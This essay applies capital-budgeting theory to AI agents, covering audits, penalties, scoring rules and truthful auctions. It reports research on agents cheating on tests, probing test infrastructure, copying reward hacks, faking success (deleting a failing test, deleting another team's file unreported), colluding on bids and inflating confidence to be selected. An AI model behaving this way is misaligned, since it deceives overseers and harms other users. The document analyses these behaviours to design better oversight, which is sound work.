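In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998), head office leaves more decisions to managers when investigating proposals is expensive, and relies on their goals being fairly close to its own. The time needed to check an agent's work varies a great deal. Running a test on a repaired program may take seconds, while judging a market analysis may take a person all afternoon. An organisation might therefore audit programming projects often and give small pieces of hard-to-check work a fixed allowance.

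### What audits do to people

Experiments have had mixed results on how much checks improve honesty. *The Effect of Accountability Pressure and Perceived Levels of Honesty* (2021) found that participants with private information padded their budgets least when they were under pressure to account for their requests. In another laboratory experiment, frequent audits with little tolerance for slack reduced padding the most, and the effect lasted after the audits became rarer. But *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It*, which tested incentive pay, also varied how effective the audits were and found no significant difference in how truthfully people reported.

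The disagreement may arise partly because people respond to the risk they perceive. In *When the Boss is Far Away and There is Shared Pay*, all participants faced the same chance of detection, but they thought random audits were more likely to catch them when their supervisor was nearby. Having the supervisor nearby also made them more honest, though less so when their pay was strongly tied to their colleagues' results.

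An AI agent's expectations about audits come from its prompt, files and training, not from worry about a nearby boss. A period of strict audits can leave managers cautious for a long time, but an agent that starts each task afresh will have no record of it unless the organisation mentions it in the prompt.

People also don't always respond to incentives as theory predicts. In *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes review experiments on a payment scheme that should make truthful reporting the best choice for every manager. Participants generally didn't report truthfully, including in a 2000 experiment by Chow, Hwang and Liao. An audit scheme that deters lying in theory could also work less well in practice.

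Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether audits improve a company's results. Gordon and Smith (1992), in *Postauditing capital expenditures and firm performance*, studied this by examining the role of managers' private information. Even a clear link between audits and performance would not prove that audits help, because well-run firms may be more likely to audit.

### Why firms audit less than theory advises

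Some economists argue that audits can be a cheaper way to deal with managers' private information than rationing capital (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2022, *Internet Appendix for “The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms”*). But firms have reasons to limit their use of audits.

Delay is probably one of them. A factory may take years to show a profit or a loss, and by then its sponsor may have another job and the market may have changed. A manager's reputation also partly substitutes for a formal audit. Hoang and colleagues cite a 1986 field study of 12 firms in which managers who had delivered larger returns in the past won approval more often.

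*Competing for Capital* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2017) gives a less obvious reason, which is that room to exaggerate can lead managers to develop better projects. In its example, two managers compete for a resource that only one can have. Each chooses the probability *q* of developing a good project, and the effort this takes reduces the manager's payoff by *q*²/2. A good project is worth 1 to the firm and a bad one is worth nothing, while winning the resource is worth 1 to the manager. The firm can see each manager's effort but not whether the project is good.

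If a perfect audit forces both managers to report honestly, each chooses *q* = 1/2, and the firm has at least one good project to fund three-quarters of the time. Without an audit, both managers always claim success, so the firm ignores their claims and funds whoever put in more effort. Both managers then compete by choosing *q* = 1, so the firm always gets a good project and does better than it would with an audit, even a free one.

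This argument applies poorly to AI agents, because the organisation pays for their effort. With honest reports, the two efforts cost 1/8 each, so the organisation gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With exaggerated reports, the efforts cost 1/2 each, so it gains 1 − 1 = 0. Delay also matters less when projects finish in days, so the case for auditing is stronger for agents than for managers.

### How large a penalty would have to be

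Suppose inflating an estimate gains the requester 200 credits, and the organisation audits one project in ten. If every audit exposes inflation, the expected penalty has to cancel the gain:

penalty × 1/10 ≥ 200, so the penalty must be at least 2,000 credits

That figure is twice the grant in the running example. Auditing half of all projects would reduce the figure to 400 credits, but auditing would cost five times as much.

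One audit usually shows only whether a project succeeded or failed. Suppose the organisation fines every audited failure among projects rated at 75%. An agent that gives this rating to projects with a true 35% chance is fined after 65% of its audits, so the fine has to be at least 200 / (0.1 × 0.65), or about 3,100 credits, to deter it. But an honest agent, whose projects have a 75% chance, is also fined after a quarter of its audits, and would lose about 77 credits per project on average through bad luck. It would be fairer to penalise an agent for a poor record over many projects, or when there is clear proof of dishonesty, such as a log showing that it left out failed trials.

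### When the agent is already gone

A manager caught inflating forecasts can lose a bonus or a promotion, but an agent that ends with its task has no money or career to lose and is gone by the time of the audit. The organisation can instead take credits from the team that ran the agent. This makes sense if an employee told the agent to make the strongest possible case, but it won't correct a habit the model learned in training.

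A threat can still affect an agent while it works, even if nobody could carry it out. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the banned behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Because the prompt combined a threat with clearer rules, the experiment can't show how much the threat contributed. A model that obeys a rule about cheating may also still inflate a forecast.

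Making an example of an agent that cheated, as firms sometimes do with people, could backfire. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested 20,111 agents built on six models and found that seeing a teammate's cheat was enough to spread it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In another test, 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These agents were gaming automated checks, not requesting budgets, but an organisation would still be wise to keep inflated requests and faked results out of the files that other agents read, including audit reports written to condemn them.

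The most practical lasting response is to discount future claims from the same model and set-up, much as firms place more trust in managers with good records. Reviewers don't have to prove intent to do this, and it can deter anyone who cares about later projects. If the discount makes a team lose four projects that would each have gained it 500 credits, the team loses 2,000 credits, the amount required by the earlier calculation. An agent that won't see those projects may not care, so for the agent the discount is more of a correction than a deterrent.

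The organisation also has to decide which record to mark down when an agent breaks a promise. With one record per model, an employee whose prompt makes the agent overpromise will hurt everyone else who uses that model. With one record per prompt, each record will contain few audits, and an employee can escape a bad record by rewording the prompt. Carrying the old record over to the reworded prompt, unless a test on past projects shows that the new wording makes a real difference, would prevent most of these escapes.

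Withdrawing an agent's right to request resources is harsher than discounting its claims. The agent goes back to a fixed allowance, and the organisation loses whatever the agent knew about its best projects. This is wasteful if the agent is merely overconfident, since a discount would fix the problem. It is appropriate for agents that fake evidence, because no discount can correct a record based on false results.

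Training goes furthest because it can change how the model makes estimates. A developer could reward a model when its estimates match audited outcomes, but the model might then learn to satisfy the auditor. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested had already learned to follow what it believed its grader rewarded. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also describes research from August in which Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

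To check whether a model has merely learned to pass audits, a developer can keep some audits out of training and make them more thorough. If the share of projects passing the usual audit rises from 50% to 80% after training, but the share passing the thorough one stays at 50%, the model has learned to pass audits without doing better work. Most organisations buy their models and can't train them on audit results, so their choice is between a discount and a ban.

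### Faked success

An audit is unreliable if the agent fakes the measure of success, as some agents do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Twenty models have taken this test, and the Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports the scores of those that cheated most.

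To see what this could do to an audit, suppose an agent's projects really succeed 35% of the time, and the agent fakes success in some of its failures. The right-hand column shows the success rate that a fooled auditor would record if that share equalled the model's cheating rate:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Recorded success rate, if the true rate is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 36% |
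| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 38% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 76% |

In the bottom row of the table, an agent that gave its projects a 75% chance of success would look perfectly calibrated, although only 35% of them had worked. The audit would then lead people to fully trust the later claims of the least honest agent. The right-hand column is only an illustration, because the rate at which an agent cheats in tests isn't the rate at which it passes off failed projects as successes at work. The scores are also imprecise. Each variant ran five times, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal.

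The figure for the worst behaviour is lower in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), written for the research organisation Transluce, reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. An auditor who ran the remaining tests would have seen them all pass.

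The agent has access to the test on its request form, so the auditor should add a check that the agent hasn't been shown. The auditor should also look for damage outside the project. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store would have passed a check of free space alone, but it had deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report.

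### Shared value and refused requests

Even an accurately reported gain may come from more than one project. Suppose one agent speeds up a company's website and another rewrites its product pages. Either change alone would bring in 1,000 credits, but together they bring in 3,000. Each agent can truthfully say that income would be 2,000 credits lower without its work, so an auditor who accepts both claims will count 4,000 credits of value instead of 3,000. The organisation could measure the combined effect by showing each change to a random group of visitors and both changes to another, but it would still have to decide how to divide the extra 1,000 between the projects. For most projects, it is simpler for the organisation to set the value in advance and for the auditor to check whether the deliverable passed its test.

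Some problems also appear late, because one agent's undetected mistake can make a later agent's work fail, as in Cuadron and Gupta's tests. Auditors can look for this by rechecking a few finished projects a month later.

Refused requests leave no results to audit. If the approver funds only requests with a corrected return above 20%, audits can show that some funded projects were bad, but not that some refused ones would have been good. To find out, an organisation can fund a few refused requests at random. Suppose that each week it refuses 100 requests for 1,000 credits each, then funds five of them anyway. If those five lose 20% on average, the organisation loses 1,000 credits a week and has 60 results after twelve weeks. Most agents' projects are small enough to make this affordable, whereas firms could hardly build factories they expect to lose money just to test their judgement.

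These trial grants also let a set-up with a poor record show that its estimates have improved. Without them, if its record brought every corrected return below the hurdle, it would never get another project, and the organisation would never learn that a new prompt or model version had fixed its estimates.

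## Rewarding agents for accurate estimates

An organisation can try to make an honest estimate the most rewarding one to submit, instead of penalising requesters after an audit. Tying managers' pay to the whole firm's results, the remedy that finance chiefs rated highest in Hoang and colleagues' survey, is a version of this.

### Sharing the whole organisation's results

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 credits and two agents each ask for all of it. Either project is worth 2,000 credits if it succeeds. Agent A believes its project has a 60% chance of success, which makes it worth 1,200 credits on average. Agent B states a 70% chance, or 1,400 credits. If A's reward depended only on its own project, A would claim 80% and get the credits. If each agent instead receives 10% of whatever the organisation earns, A can expect 140 credits when B's project is funded and 120 when its own is, so A has a reason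 to report its real estimate of 60%.

A no longer has that reason if it distrusts B. If A suspects that B's real chance is 50%, it expects only 100 credits from letting B win, so it does better by exaggerating. Two agents that suspect each other could both write 95%.

In 1979, the economists Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb described a way for firms to avoid this problem. Each requester's reward depends on the actual result of its own project and the forecasts for everyone else's. When B wins, A receives 10% of the 1,400 credits that B forecast, whatever B's project delivers. A therefore gets 140 credits by being honest and 120 on average by exaggerating. If B had forecast only 1,100, an honest A would win and expect 120 credits instead of 110. In either case, A does best by stating what it believes, and it doesn't have to guess whether B is honest.

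The organisation now pays for forecasts that may never come true, but it can pay less by subtracting a charge from each agent's reward. The charge is 10% of what the other projects would have been worth, according to their agents' forecasts, if that agent had not applied. A is charged 140 credits, so it ends with nothing if it is honest and loses 20 if it exaggerates and wins. B is charged 120 and keeps 20. An agent can't change its charge by changing its own report, so A is still 20 credits better off being honest. The winner is in effect charged according to what the runner-up's project was worth, as in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

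Both profit sharing and the Groves scheme invite free-riding. With a 10% share, an agent that makes its project worth 100 credits more gains only 10. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, worked out the effect on an agent that pays for its own tokens, chooses its model in secret and receives a share of the value it produces. For a given model:

accuracy = *M* × (1 − τ / share)

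Here *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and τ is the share of the work's value below which the agent spends no tokens. If *M* is 90% and τ is 4%, the client does best by offering a share of √0.04 = 20%, and the agent reaches 72% accuracy. If the agent kept the full value of its work, it would spend twice as many tokens and reach 86%. A low share can also lead the agent to use a cheaper model. In simulations, simple learning algorithms settled close to the predicted contracts, but nobody has shown that a prompted language model would. The problem mainly concerns agents hired from outside vendors, since an agent whose organisation pays for its tokens saves nothing by doing less.

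The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. If the pool could fund both projects, A and B could both forecast 95%. Without the charge, each would then receive 10% of the other's higher forecast and lose nothing, because both projects would get funded anyway. The charge removes this gain but makes another kind of collusion possible. If A agrees to forecast nothing, B wins without being charged, and the two can take turns doing this.

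Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, observed this kind of restraint among agents running on Gemini Pro. Two agents repeatedly bid for a resource, paid what they bid and received shares in proportion to their bids. If both bid selfishly, each would offer 0.5 and make a profit of 0.5. If both offered 0.1, each would still get the same share but make 0.9. Agents told to maximise their profit in a single round bid selfishly. When the prompt described ten rounds and pointed out the gain from lowering bids together, the agents lowered their bids, communicating only through the bids themselves.

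That prompt practically explained how to collude, so the experiment shows that agents can collude but not whether they would think of it themselves. With more than two agents, collusion broke down when they could see only the total of all bids. An organisation can therefore make collusion harder by hiding each agent's requests from the others.

### Scoring the estimate

Another approach is to reward the estimate's accuracy directly. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, compares the stated probability *r* with the result *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

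score = 1 − (*r* − *y*)²

If the agent believes the chance of success is *q*, it expects a score of 1 − (1 − *r*)² with probability *q* and 1 − *r*² with probability 1 − *q*. Adding these up gives:

expected score = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²

The agent controls only the last term, which is smallest when *r* equals *q*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. An agent that believes 55% and writes 55% expects a score of 0.7525. Writing 75% instead lowers its expected score by 0.2² = 0.04, to 0.7125.

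The score must use the squared error. If it were 1 minus the size of the error, an agent that believed the probability was 55% would maximize its expected score by writing 100%, and one that believed it was 45% would do so by writing 0%.

### The problem at the cut-off

The score gives an agent a reason to be honest only if nothing else depends on its answer. When the estimate also decides who gets funded, the agent weighs the lost points against the benefit of funding. Raising an estimate by *d* costs the score's weight times *d*², while crossing the cut-off brings the whole benefit at once. Exaggerating pays if:

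benefit > weight × *d*²

With a weight of 1 and a benefit of 0.04, an agent gains by raising its estimate by less than 20 percentage points if the higher estimate reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 60%, every agent that believes its chance is between 40% and 60% does best by writing 60%.

Raising the weight to 16 narrows this range to between 55% and 60%. No weight eliminates it, because an agent that believes its chance is 59% needs to add only one point, which barely lowers its expected reward. When the cut-off is fixed, a heavy weight still limits the losses from exaggeration. In the running example, a project with a 55% chance returns 10%, not far below the 20% from a project with a 60% chance. Under hard rationing, the cut-off depends on what other agents write, so each agent's exaggeration can raise it for the others.

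*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* measured how language models respond to these incentives. On each of 200 web-search tasks, six agents running on Qwen and DeepSeek models stated how confident they were in what they had found, and the system selected the two most confident. The researchers then kept the findings fixed and asked for the confidence again under three conditions:

| What the agent was told | Average rise in confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off |
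|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on the answer | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| Selection brings a benefit | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection brings a benefit, and accuracy earns a Brier score | 0.070 | 51.6% |

Eligible agents were those whose original confidence was below the selection threshold. When selection brought a benefit, nearly all of them raised their confidence enough to be selected. Scoring agents with the Brier score reduced the average increase by about two-thirds, but half of the eligible agents still crossed the threshold.

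The researchers gave both the benefit and the score a value of 1. Raising a probability by less than 1 lowers the score by less than 1 point, which is less than the benefit of crossing, so an agent that calculated perfectly would always have crossed. The agents that held back were more honest than their incentives required. Giving the score more weight would probably have held back more agents, so 51.6% isn't the best that a plain score can do.

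Even when nothing depended on the answer, the second confidence figure differed from the first by 0.185 on average. An approver that asks an agent for its confidence only once should therefore expect the figure to include a good deal of random variation.

### Taking back the benefit of selection

Under compensated proper scoring, the organisation deducts the benefit an agent gets from being selected, which leaves only the Brier score. In the earlier example, an agent that raises its estimate from 55% to 60% gains 0.04 from being funded, has the same 0.04 deducted, and loses 0.0025 on its score. The agent therefore does best by reporting its honest estimate, however close it is to the cut-off.

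The researchers propose audited pivot scoring, which adds the Groves incentives to compensated scoring. It rewards a selected agent for its actual result and subtracts what the agents it displaced could have contributed. Suppose there is one place, worth 1 point if the work succeeds. Agent A believes its chance is 60%, B reports 70%, and A reports 71% to be selected. Under compensated scoring, A loses 0.11² ≈ 0.012. Under audited pivot scoring, A also expects to gain 0.6 and lose 0.7, so its total loss is about 0.112. The scheme therefore penalizes small exaggerations much more heavily when they change who is selected.

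In a separate test, the researchers gave agents a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report but did not point out the best one:

| Scheme | Average distance from original confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off | Tasks with the same selection as under honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
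| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both schemes nearly eliminated exaggeration, and the simpler one more often led to the selection that honest reports would have produced. But the agents' task was easy because they saw their original confidence and their rivals' reports, and only had to choose from a list of payoffs. The result shows that these models usually follow incentives that somebody has calculated for them, but not that they could work out the incentives from a description of the rules.

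Audited pivot scoring may be safer when the payoffs are only approximate. In a test where a program chose the reports, adding small random errors to its payoff estimates changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring.

The researchers also used a program to show how much exaggeration can harm diagnosis. Six specialist agents had diagnosed 50 database faults, and the system could pass on only two of the six diagnoses for each fault. When the program chose the reports that earned the highest reward, diagnosis succeeded 62.7% of the time under the Brier score alone and 90.7% of the time under audited pivot scoring.

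Both schemes depend on the organisation knowing exactly how much selection is worth to the agent. When the organisation took back the right amount, both schemes matched the honest selection every time. When the program's true benefit differed from that amount by 5%, audited pivot scoring matched it in only 46.5% of cases and compensated scoring in about 15%. The proofs also assume that agents care only about the current round, are indifferent to risk, don't collude and can't change their work after seeing the rules.

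Random checks can replace a full audit if the organisation divides each audited score by the chance of an audit. With a one-in-ten chance, each audited score is multiplied by ten, so the average incentive stays the same. But the variance of individual rewards is then 15 to 30 times as high as under full auditing, and the organisation audits nobody in more than half of the rounds.

The researchers could score even rejected agents, because a web-search result exists whether or not the system selects it. A refused project never runs, so it has no result to score. If the organisation scores only funded projects, an agent that believes its project has a 55% chance of success expects about 0.75 points if it is funded and none if it isn't, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. Deducting points for errors instead would give the agent a reason to avoid funding. The organisation could fund a few refused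 requests at random and give their scores more weight to make up for the refused requests it can't score. The trial grants that help it check its own refusals could serve this purpose too.

Better scores also don't guarantee better choices. When the researchers had agents discuss their findings before reporting, the average squared error of their estimates fell from 0.414 to 0.198. But selecting agents by these estimates led to worse search results, because the ranking they produced was less useful. An organisation that adopts a score should therefore check whether the projects it selects also improve.

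### What points mean to an agent

A bonus motivates a manager who wants money. Points given to an AI agent can be described in its prompt, used in its training, or exchanged for future resources, and they work differently in each case.

Points in a prompt clearly have some effect, since the Brier score reduced exaggeration even though agents had nothing to gain outside the experiment. Ramp's agents, by contrast, spent no less when their score depended on using fewer tokens. An agent may respond more to points when choosing a single number than when it has to remember them over hundreds of steps, though nobody has tested this explanation.

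If a motive comes from the prompt, an organisation can remove it by rewriting the prompt. Points are therefore more useful when the motive comes from elsewhere, such as training or an employee who wants the project to go ahead. But then the organisation doesn't know how strong the motive is, so it can't tell how many points would cancel it.

Using a score as a training reward could have a strong effect, given how closely the late version of o3 followed what it believed its grader rewarded. The developer would have to make sure that the estimates don't decide which projects get funded during training. If training also rewards finished projects, and only projects with high estimates get to run, the model faces the same cut-off and can learn to write whatever estimate clears it. Choosing at random which training projects run would avoid this.

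An agent scored on its forecasts may also be able to influence the result. If it honestly forecasts a 60% chance of success and does its best, its expected score is 0.76. If it forecasts 0% and fails on purpose, it scores 1. Having one copy of the model make the forecast and another do the work removes this incentive, provided the working copy isn't rewarded for making the forecast come true.

The organisation can also convert scores into future budget, but this mainly motivates the team behind the agent. Team members can care about their projects for reasons the organisation can't measure, such as a promotion or a deadline, so it would struggle to cut their future budget by exactly what the funding is worth to them. The organisation can avoid that calculation by discounting an agent's later estimates according to its past record.

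### Can agents take part in truthful auctions?

In a second-price auction, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, because bidding less can lose an item worth buying and bidding more can win one at a loss. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this principle to more complicated allocations by charging each winner the value the others lose because it won.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that VCG fails for language models because the same model can prefer different outcomes under different prompts. The thesis offers a proof that, for some prompts, an agent gains by misreporting, but the proof reverses the sign of the standard VCG charge. In the example with A and B, if A exaggerates and wins, it should gain 1,200 credits and pay 1,400. Under Guo's formula, A would instead receive 1,400 credits for displacing B, so it would exaggerate.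 With the standard charge, the agent doesn't gain from the misreport in the proof, because an honest report already produces the allocation with the highest total value under the agent's current preferences.

The concern behind the argument is still reasonable. If one employee's prompt leads an agent to value an hour of GPU time at 12 credits and another employee's prompt leads to a value of 6, an auction will favour the first employee even if the two projects are equally good. Truthful bidding doesn't prevent this, because each agent bids the value its prompt led it to hold. The organisation can limit the problem by setting the value of each deliverable itself and asking the agent only to estimate its chance of success.

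Some models bid truthfully far more often than others. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two small models from Meta. The winning bid was exactly truthful in every auction with Llama 4 Scout but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, where bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90. The right bidder won every auction with both models, so an organisation that looked only at the outcomes would have missed the difference. Bidding errors of that size could change the winner if two projects were close in value.

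Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared models with people in second-price auctions. They estimated the human figure from published experiments:

| Bidder | Average error, as a share of the average truthful bid |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% |
| People | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% |

GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid close to perfectly. People usually bid too much, but GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little. If an organisation sold GPU time to agents like the latter two, they might understate what the time was worth to them.

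Changing the auction format can correct some of these mistakes. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave four error-prone models items worth up to $49. In one version, the models submitted a single bid, and in the other, the price rose in steps and they only had to decide at each step whether to stay in. With single bids, Google's Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 too little on average, but with the rising price it dropped out only $0.30 too early. Many of the models' written plans called for bidding below value to leave room for a profit, which may explain the errors with single bids. That strategy makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but not when it pays the second-highest.

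The prompt's wording also affected how accurately the models bid. A short explanation that the bid determines who wins, not what the winner pays, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Telling the models to be risk-averse raised it to $4.71, although the items' value to them hadn't changed. An employee who adds "be careful with money" to an agent's prompt could therefore cause the agent to lose auctions it should win. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose weaker models, and more capable ones bid almost truthfully without help.

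In Shah and colleagues' tests of auctions with a rising price, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no bids. It would be more practical to explain the payment rule to the agent, have it state its maximum once, and let software do the bidding.

In all of these truthfulness tests, the prompt included the item's value. An agent bidding for GPU time has to estimate the value of that time from its chance of success, so if it is overconfident, even a truthful bid will be too high. GPT-5-mini's error rose from 0.2% to 14.8% in auctions where the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a rough indication of its value. The bidder that overestimates the most tends to win such an auction, which economists call the winner's curse. The organisation would therefore need to use each agent's past results to correct its estimate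 before using it to bid.
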